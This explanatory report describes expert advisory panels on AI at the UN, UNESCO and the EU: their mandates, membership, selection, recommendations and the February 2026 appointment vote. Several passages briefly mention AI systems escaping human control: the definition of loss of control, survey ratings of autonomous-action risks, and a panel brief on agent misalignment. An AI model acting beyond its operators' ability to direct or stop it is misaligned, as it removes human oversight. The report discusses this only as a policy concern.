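# Expert advisory panels on AI risk at the United Nations and the European Parliament

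## What are these expert panels, and who sets them up?

An expert advisory panel on AI is a group of specialists that a public institution appoints to study and report on what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people might oversee it. The members may be computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists, journalists or engineers from industry. Other people decide what to do with their advice. The European Commission assembled such a group in 2018, UNESCO in 2020 and the UN Secretary-General in 2023. The UN's newest panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). It has 40 members from every region of the world and issued its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026.

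The panels are easy to confuse because their names are similar. In the first half of 2026, the UN and the European Commission each appointed a "Scientific Panel" on AI, with different members and jobs. The European Parliament has a Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, whose members are all politicians.

### The institutions behind the panels

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, cannot pass laws for its members but can create bodies inside the UN. In September 2024 the member states agreed to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They promised in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and others on how to govern AI. They established both on 26 August 2025 through a single resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the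 establishment and functioning* (2025), which limits both to non-military AI.

The UN Secretary-General heads the organization's staff and can convene advisers without a vote of the General Assembly. António Guterres, who held the post throughout this period, did so in October 2023 when he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, or UN Advisory Body. It had 39 members from 33 countries and a 12-month mandate, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres had a smaller role in forming the UN Scientific Panel. He recommended 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly made the appointments in February 2026.

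UNESCO, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a separate agency within the UN system, with its own member states and head, the Director-General. In 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 experts to draft a text on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted the following year. UNESCO staff also helped review the more than 2,600 candidates for the UN Scientific Panel, as Guterres noted in the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

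EU citizens elect the European Parliament every five years. Parliament can amend, adopt or reject most EU laws together with the Council, where national governments sit, but normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write the first draft. The Commission also makes sure that companies and countries obey EU laws. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, under the AI Act of 2024.

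Most of the EU's expert groups on AI serve the Commission, not Parliament. The Commission appointed the 2018 High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. It also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a broader Advisory Forum, both with two-year terms, to advise the AI Office and national authorities (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also advises the Commission, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Parliament is involved only as a lawmaker. It helped write the AI Act, whose Article 68 created the Scientific Panel, but the Commission picks the experts and receives what they write.

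Parliament's own source of scientific advice is much older. It launched STOA, today the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, in 1987, in response to what EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes as legislators' growing need for independent and accessible information about science. (EPTA is a network of parliamentary offices for technology assessment.)

### What an advisory panel is not

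The UN Scientific Panel has no regulatory power over anyone. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and a government faces no penalty for ignoring its reports. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand documents from a company that makes a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules for such models.

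The Commission's AI Act scientific panel has 60 members. Its powers include requesting information and sending the AI Office formal warnings, called qualified alerts, about possible EU-wide risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office, not the panel, decides whether to act on an alert.

A panel also differs from a negotiation between governments, in which diplomats follow instructions from their capitals and trade wording until enough states can accept the text. That text may fall well short of what the evidence supports. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the resolution of August 2025 was itself the product of several months of such bargaining in New York. The experts who now sit on the UN Scientific Panel do not bargain with states over their findings, and the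 UN does not review or approve those findings. They present their annual report at the Global Dialogue, and governments decide what to do next. Governments use the Dialogue, which lasts at most two days a year, to compare practices and look for common ground, but it is not a regulator.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a drawback of keeping experts and diplomats apart. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. A panel that gives too much weight to either need loses authority. This is presumably why the resolution gives governments a say over who sits on the UN Scientific Panel but not over what its members conclude.

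Committees of elected politicians and expert panels choose their members differently. In the European Parliament, the political groups choose who sits on each committee, and the mix should mirror Parliament as a whole as far as possible, according to *Members of Parliament's committees and subcommittees* (EU Reporter, 2024). This arrangement is meant to balance the parties, whereas the General Assembly put expertise first for the UN Scientific Panel. It also asked for a balance of regions and genders and for "due consideration" of governments' nominees, so politics still plays a part in the selection.

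STOA falls between the two types. Its members are elected politicians who choose the topics and carry the political responsibility, while outside experts supply the studies. *Busquin to head Parliament's scientific assessment panel* (CORDIS, 2004) describes how a parliamentary committee can ask STOA for an independent assessment of a technical option. When a newspaper reports that "a European Parliament panel" has looked into AI, it is therefore referring to a panel of politicians that relied on a study by outside experts.

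### "Personal capacity" and "non-prescriptive"

The founding documents of the UN bodies repeatedly say that members serve "in a personal capacity", which means they speak for themselves. A Chilean professor on the UN Scientific Panel represents neither Chile nor their university. A ministry may not send a substitute, and having an employee on the Panel does not make an employer's position the Panel's position.

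The phrase concerns whose views the members express, and they may still have ties to governments or companies. The UN Advisory Body included experts from both, and Minkara, of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, lists the private sector and government among the backgrounds of the UN Scientific Panel's members too. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced its first report, it called the members "independent of any government, company or institution". That is true of their role but may not be true of who pays their salaries. The General Assembly therefore requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

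Because the members serve in a personal capacity and no one votes on behalf of a state, they look for broad agreement among themselves, and none of them has to endorse every sentence of a report. The UN AI Advisory Body worked the same way, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, is based on what the members called a "majority consensus".

The second phrase, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", describes what the UN Scientific Panel may write. The panel should help governments decide, but it may not tell them what to decide. For example, its members could report how often a safeguard fails and what happened in countries that made outside testing compulsory, but they could not tell other countries to make it compulsory. They applied this rule in September 2026 in a short report on a security incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The report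 reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers and made no recommendations.

The difference between listing options and recommending them is less clear than it sounds, because choosing which options to list already steers the reader towards some and away from others. The rule also applies only to the Panel's reports. At the launch of the first one, Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay".

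Unlike the UN Scientific Panel, other panels can make recommendations. The Secretary-General convened the UN Advisory Body to do so, and one of its recommendations was to create the UN Scientific Panel. The European Group on Ethics and the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement on AI on 16 November 2026. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) counts four recommendations in it. The restriction on the UN Scientific Panel may make it seem more reticent than the European advisers.

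### Four terms from the reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean AI that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The same model may draft a contract, translate a poem and find the error in a computer program. A task-specific system does one job, such as screening photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and testers can check how well it does that job. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, which is a large part of why lawmakers and panels treat such models separately.

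An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal by itself, using whatever tools it has, such as a web browser or a company's email account. For example, a chatbot can list the steps for cancelling a subscription, while an agent can log in and cancel it. Many agents run on a general-purpose model, so the two terms overlap. Roughly speaking, an agent is a model with tools and permission to use them.

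The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", operators who halt a system once, perhaps by luck, may still lack control of it. The definition does not require the system to be conscious or a catastrophe to occur.

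Human oversight is the ability of people to monitor an AI system, intervene in what it does and answer for the outcome. Policy documents often refer to keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person supervises the system's work and makes the final decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having such a person is not enough in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on research into automation. In their view, the makers of today's agents give overseers almost no means to catch mistakes, and long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, an organisation that formally has human oversight can still be close to losing control.

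### The bodies in one table

The table also includes the International AI Safety Report, which belongs to neither the UN nor the EU but covers many of the same topics. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, United Kingdom, commissioned the series. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

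STOA had 15 members in 2004. Filote and Furman (2024), in *Linking tech, science & policy*, count four in its leadership and 23 others, while the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)* gives 28. The table uses the 2024 count for STOA and, for the Advisory Forum, the figure in Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

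| Body | Year | Who appointed the members | Members | Whom they advise | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOA | 1987 | Committees of the European Parliament, from among its own members | 27 | European Parliament | Studies by outside experts |
| EU expert group of 2018 | 2018 | European Commission | 52 | European Commission | Ethics guidelines for AI (2019) |
| UNESCO's expert group | 2020 | UNESCO's Director-General | 24 | UNESCO and its member states | Draft of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI |
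| UN Advisory Body | 2023 | UN Secretary-General | 39 | UN Secretary-General | *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Governments and international organisations nominated the advisory panel | Over 100 contributing experts | Governments | A report series, latest edition February 2026 |
| UN Scientific Panel | Created 2025, appointed 2026 | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40 | UN member states, through the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue | Annual report and shorter thematic briefs |
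| AI Act scientific panel | 2026 | European Commission | 60 | AI Office and national authorities | Advice on general-purpose AI, and qualified alerts |
| AI Act Advisory Forum | 2026 | European Commission | 174 | AI Office and national authorities | Advice on standards and on applying the AI Act |

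## What did the UN's earlier expert groups on AI recommend?

Two expert groups advised the UN system on AI before the UN Scientific Panel existed. UNESCO's group drafted ethical rules in 2020, and governments revised and adopted them the following year. The UN Advisory Body, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024, studied which international institutions are needed for AI. Some people served on both. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the UNESCO group, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Amandeep Singh Gill was one of UNESCO's 24 experts, as India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* reported. He later became the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, and his office ran the UN Advisory Body's secretariat.

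### UNESCO's experts and the 2021 Recommendation

In November 2019, UNESCO's 193 member states gave the organization two years to write a first global standard on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology had already made a preliminary study and found that no existing global instrument covered the whole field. UP' Magazine's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the choice of experts lay with the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, rather than with the member states.

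The group began drafting in spring 2020, and UNESCO then asked outsiders to comment. More than ten UN bodies, including the International Labour Organization and the UN human rights office, sent a joint contribution in July, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. The experts revised their text at an online meeting from 31 August to 4 September, which IFACCA announced in *UNESCO's expert group revises the draft text of the Recommendation* (2020).

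Governments then took charge of the text. Kaushik's *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) describes how UNESCO submitted it to a special committee of technical and legal experts. The first sentence illustrates the changes that followed. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with the "profound and dynamic impact" of AI on societies, ecosystems and human lives. The version governments approved on 25 June 2021, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), refers instead to "positive and negative impacts" and adds the environment to the list. It also attributes the influence on human thinking to the use of AI rather than to AI itself, a small edit that fits a text that holds people responsible for what AI systems do.

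UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation in the last days of its November 2021 session. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the date as 24 November, while AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) gives it as 23 November.

The Recommendation's best-known passage reads "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. (Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the result.) Gabriela Ramos, who led the work at UNESCO, called such technologies invasive and said that they infringe on human rights, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The newspaper overstated the passage by calling it a ban, because the verb is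 "should" and the Recommendation does not bind the states that adopted it. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group in Berlin, still welcomed the passage and complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act had nothing like it.

Computer Weekly reports two rules for lawmakers. A human being must always bear ultimate responsibility, and no AI system should have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or stand trial in its own name. Without the second rule, a developer could try to blame the system for an accident.

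UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) also asks governments to introduce impact assessments, which identify the good and harm an AI system may do, particularly to human rights and vulnerable people, and how to prevent or monitor the harm. UNESCO has since developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to find gaps in their own preparations for AI.

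### Who sat on the UN Advisory Body?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, but did not launch one until 26 October 2023. He asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of that year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development targets for 2030. He set out these tasks in a speech, the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*.

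Under the UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, reprinted in its final report, members were invited to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. However, they also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect" UN structures and the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry. Donors, not the UN's regular budget, paid for the small secretariat.

Member states could nominate candidates for the UN AI Advisory Body, and anyone else could do so through a public call that closed on 31 August 2023. In *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UN allowed people to nominate themselves and promised to judge them on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute". The UN counted over 2,000 nominations. A slide deck by the Advisory Body gives more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, and the figures may differ because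 some people received several nominations. The UN first planned for up to 32 experts, but Guterres chose 38 and added Gill as the member secretary.

Before any members were appointed, 28 civil society organisations complained about the procedure in a letter to Gill, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wrote that three weeks were too short for them to agree on joint candidates. They asked for six more weeks, published selection criteria, the names of all nominees and a firm promise of civil society seats, since the call had said only that such experts "may" be included. Guterres met the last of these four requests by appointing several people from civil society, including Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation.

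The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists four other members who worked for technology companies: Natasha Crampton at Microsoft, Mira Murati at OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano at Sony and Nazneen Rajani at Hugging Face. At least eight held posts in a national government, parliament or regulator. The rest included a Franciscan friar who lectures in Rome, two professors from China, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on risks to human survival. The UN AI Advisory Body's own press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), described the group as the world's "most representative expert group" of its kind.

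The obvious objection is that company employees had a conflict of interest when they helped decide whether to propose a global regulator that might one day inspect their employers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) instead recommended that the UN Scientific Panel have experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government", and that separate councils be set up for companies and civil society to give their views.

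Guterres had wanted this mix of members. He said that they would work independently, and each served in a personal capacity. In their final report, the members argued that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. This is a good reason to consult companies, but a weaker one for giving their executives a vote. The executives did not keep criticism of their industry out of the report. The UN AI Advisory Body objected to the concentration of wealth and decisions "among a handful of private AI developers and deployers" and accused companies of "open-washing", or calling models open when they disclose little about them. But the report gives only the majority consensus, so readers cannot tell what each member argued about creating an agency.

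### The interim report

The members wrote their interim report in under two months and launched it on 21 December 2023. They proposed five principles for any new institution. It should include everyone, serve the public interest, govern data together with AI, work through a network of existing institutions with wide support, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals.

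They also listed seven functions that somebody would have to perform internationally, and ranked them by how much authority each would need:

1. Scan the horizon for risks and build scientific consensus.
2. Make national approaches compatible with one another and with agreed norms.
3. Mediate between standards and between frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help people to develop and use AI, including through liability rules and cross-border testing.
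5. Share data, computing power and talent for development.
6. Organise reporting and peer review between countries.
7. Write norms, check compliance and hold violators to account.

Scientists can do the first tasks on this list without anyone's permission, but the last ones would require a treaty. UN AI Advisory Body (2023) included emergency response and "binding accountability norms" among the possible tasks. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* asked whether the UN should build its own institutions, rely on bodies that already have binding rules, or merely act as "a kind of global scold".

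The public could comment until 31 March 2024. More than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent over 250 submissions, and more than 500 experts joined 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as children, agriculture, faith and military AI. The principle about human rights and international law won the most support from governments, companies and civil society alike. On enforcement, some respondents asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth", but the overall feedback was that nobody had yet made the case for such powers.

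### The survey of outside experts

In May 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body had Gill's office survey experts around the world on what harm they expected from AI in the next 18 months. The office invited people from its own networks and the Advisory Body's, then added more from regions that had few respondents. Between 13 and 25 May, 348 people from 68 countries answered. The Advisory Body did not publish the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

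Seven in ten respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in that period. The office then asked them to rate 14 kinds of harm on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings, for the six harms that worried respondents most and the two that worried them least.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
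|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from the concentration of wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
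| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The top six are all either things people do with AI or harms they already suffer from it. The bottom two are accidents involving AI systems acting on their own. Respondents may have rated these accidents low because they considered them unlikely or mild, or because the question covered only 2024 and 2025. Someone who expected loss of control in 2030 had no reason to rate it highly. Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named AI agents as a trend that could have surprising or significant effects on risk.

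Half the respondents in the UN Advisory Body's sample came from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, and half from everywhere else. The Advisory Body called the sample "strong" and "balanced", but this even split does not make it representative. The Asia-Pacific region has more than half of the world's people but supplied 18% of the answers, and only 13 respondents came from Eastern Europe. Three quarters of all respondents claimed expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI or technology, while 127 of the 348 had trained or developed AI systems.

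The survey answers show which worries were common among the people the UN consulted. They do not show what AI experts in general believe, because the organisers chose whom to ask and the experts chose whether to answer, and they do not measure how probable each harm is. Women reported more concern than men about all 14 harms. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried than Western respondents about most of the harms, including autonomous actions by AI. Respondents with experience of developing AI were slightly less worried than the rest.

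The members concluded from these differences that a group that leaves out some regions will miss some risks. They also argued that governments should ask who is vulnerable, as well as ranking harms. In the survey, 188 people gave usable answers to an open-ended version of that question. The most common answers were the global South, with 46 mentions, and marginalised communities, with 43.

### The seven recommendations

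The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared on 19 September 2024 and identified three shortcomings in how the world governs AI. First, representation is unequal. Seven rich countries had joined all seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's and the Bletchley Declaration, while 118 countries had joined none. Of those 118, 48 were in Africa and none were Western European countries or their allies. Second, coordination is poor because regional initiatives, standards bodies and UN agencies work separately. Third, implementation lags behind promises because many countries lack the money, skills and computing power to act on them.

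| Recommendation | What it would do | Gap it was meant to fill |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and issue shorter reports on development and on new risks | Governments know less than the companies that run large AI labs, and existing assessments leave out many regions |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and, voluntarily, to share serious incidents | Most countries have no seat where others discuss AI governance |
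| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and find what is missing | Standards bodies have no common language |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, data and computing power | National and regional efforts lack money and contact with one another |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools | No existing fund has the size or mandate for this |
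| Global AI data framework | Agree on principles for training data, on records of its origin and on model contracts for sharing it | No global rules exist, and data on many languages and regions is scarce |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six, talk to outside groups and advise the Secretary-General | UN agencies each handle a part of AI, and none handles the whole |

The UN AI Advisory Body's most detailed recommendation was for a scientific panel, and it led to today's UN Scientific Panel. The Body suggested 30 to 50 members and an initial period of three to five years. The panel would collect and explain other people's research for scientists, governments and the public, but not necessarily do its own. This was partly because so much basic research on AI had moved into private companies, where financial interests may steer it.

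The standards exchange was a response to the rapid growth in AI standards. Four large standards organisations had adopted 117 standards related to AI by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but there were still no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Two products could therefore meet fairness standards that defined the word differently.

The network, the fund and the data framework were meant for countries with little AI of their own. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. The members did not promise to change that, and wrote that even the richest countries struggle to get enough computing power. They wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide", for instance with enough shared equipment to train a smaller model that advises farmers in their own language. The data framework would create no new legal rights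 and would rely more on template contracts than on binding law.

Outside the numbered list, the members took a firmer position on weapons, writing that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and urging states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The UN Scientific Panel cannot make such recommendations because its mandate covers only non-military AI.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

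When the group began work, Henshall (2023) noted in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that it would have little power itself but could shape a future UN agency for AI. The members discussed such an agency at length and decided against recommending one for the time being. In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body gave three main reasons: the consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency that could monitor and enforce, member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the members wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. Binding powers would also need a treaty first.

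The members found AI a poor fit for the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and in return helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Nuclear weapons require large plants that are difficult to hide and particular materials that are hard to obtain and mostly under state control. AI has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to count, and private companies own many of the most capable systems. The members also found aviation a poor model, because civil aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, whereas general-purpose AI can serve both civil and military purposes.

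The members wrote that an agency might become necessary if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that countries kept their obligations. The members admitted that AI moves so fast that "waiting for a threat to emerge" may mean responding too late, so they wanted the scientific panel and the policy dialogue to watch for threats. This helps only if governments can agree on an agency faster than the danger grows. The report's own example of chemical weapons is discouraging, because the first limits date from 1899 and the full convention from 1993.

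Other critics objected to the design of the seven proposals. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital, which had organised the letter about nominations, called the result a "plug-in" compared with the ambitious interim report. The interim report had started from the functions that the world needs, but Global Partners Digital thought the final one filled gaps in existing arrangements and gave too little weight to common norms based on human rights. It also wanted the UN to build up its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before widening access to AI, and warned that a central AI office, probably in New York, could be harder for outsiders to influence than today's scattered forums.

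The final report described the proposed office as small, with staff on loan from existing agencies and a duty to consult civil society, and it put human rights at the centre of all seven proposals. The advisory body's members wrote that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had "resolved to do both". Their claim to ambition is fair on funding, since they estimated that the necessary investment in AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. It is less convincing on authority, because none of the seven proposals would have allowed the UN to compel a company or a government to do anything.

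## How does the UN Scientific Panel work, and how were its 40 members chosen?

Governments accepted the UN Advisory Body's idea of a scientific panel but disagreed about how much control they should have over it. The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which began with a consultation of member states on 17 January 2025, according to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, on 26 August without a vote. It is four pages long and leaves much for the Panel's members to decide.

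### The terms of reference

The members write one summary report a year for the Global Dialogue and may also issue thematic briefs (short reports on single subjects) whenever they think one is necessary. The UN General Assembly asked them to synthesise and analyse "existing research", so they compare other people's studies and do not run experiments. They also have no right to demand data from companies or governments.

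The members therefore depend on what others publish, and publication is slow. When the Panel's co-chairs first briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, one of them, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that studies of AI's effects take months or years and that companies release the technology without waiting for them. His remarks are in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

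At the same briefing, several governments asked for recommendations, which the Panel may not give. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China and the Philippines also hoped for recommendations, while India warned against "policy prescription". Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because governments would otherwise politicise it very quickly.

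The exclusion of military AI has also caused confusion. In February 2026, a journalist asked António Guterres about the use of AI in Gaza. He answered that he hoped the Panel would clarify "what exactly is happening" with AI weapons (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*), but the resolution does not allow it to do so. Bengio was more careful in June, saying that the members had left out military applications but would cover cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists. This distinction is hard to maintain, since a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a company's security staff, a criminal gang and an army.

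The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. On 3 March 2026 they elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear what governments think of the panel's work.

Each member's term runs until 11 February 2029, but the Panel may not last that long in its present form. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Governments that dislike the Panel's findings cannot vote them down, but they could change its mandate about halfway through the members' terms.

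### What governments changed in the drafts

In a draft of 15 May 2025, negotiators proposed that an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people choose the panel's members. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, governments would have nominated ten of the 20 for election by a plenary on AI, and the Secretary-General would have picked the other ten. Negotiators had dropped the committee by 4 June, when they issued a shorter text that CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes as less detailed than earlier drafts. From then on, the plan was for the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people and the General Assembly to appoint them.

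The table compares the next three drafts with the final text.

| Provision | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Final, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates disclose conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Most members of one nationality | No limit | Two | No limit | Two |
| Most members from one employer or institution | No limit | No limit | Two | Two |
| UN employees | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
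| Nominations that deserve "due consideration" | From governments and others | From governments and others | Not mentioned | From governments |
| Briefings to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Publication of donations | Not required | Required | Required | Required |

Most of these changes made the Panel more independent, or at least easier to check. The disclosure rule became stricter in June, but its wording became somewhat less precise. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, whereas the draft of 24 June and the final resolution refer to "all conflicts of interest", so a candidate could argue that a merely perceived conflict no longer counts.

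The June drafts treated nominations from governments and from everyone else equally. Negotiators dropped both from the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, and in August they restored only the governments'. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and a loose channel for guiding the Panel's administration. He says rich countries fiercely opposed any channel through which governments might influence the experts. The final text favours governments in nominations but includes no such channel.

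Negotiators also widened the military exclusion. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists an explicit clarification of the exclusion among the additions of 24 June. The clarification first applied to the focus of the resolution, and in July negotiators extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

People outside government had little part in these talks. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complained that civil society, academics, companies and the communities most affected by AI were invited only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The documents record two such sessions, on 18 February and 2 April. After the April session, organisations and individuals sent the two ambassadors written comments in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and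 Global Dialogue* (2025). By June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) raised "serious concerns" about whether the Panel and the Dialogue would be transparent and grounded in human rights.

The final resolution only partly addresses that concern, because governments included human rights among the Global Dialogue's topics but not among the Panel's tasks. The Panel's members have since chosen to create a working group on human rights, information and democracy, though the resolution does not require them to cover the subject.

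### From 2,600 applications to a list of 40

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* sought three kinds of expertise: AI itself, including safety and security; uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and transport; and related subjects such as ethics, international law and risk assessment. Candidates filled in a form and emailed a curriculum vitae of up to three pages, in English. The UN does not pay members. This probably favours people whose employers let them do the work in office hours, since Bengio says most members attended two or three meetings a week while preparing the first report.

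More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. The International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN digital office, told journalists that the main criterion was recognised expertise in AI and that geography and gender also played a part, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). Guterres sent his list of 40 nominees to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026.

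Iran had argued the previous year that the selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and Rahimi-Midani reports that other governments quietly agreed. In the end, UN officials screened the candidates and governments voted on a finished list. This protected the experts from bargaining over individual seats, but it left governments with no simple way to act on an objection to one person.

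### The vote of February 2026 and the US objections

Ukraine abstained on the whole list of experts on 12 February 2026. Its representative supported the Panel but expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. According to the UN summary of the meeting, he cited the expert's links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a large state-owned bank.

The General Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one. It appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that the Assembly had voted "overwhelmingly", which is true of the votes cast, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

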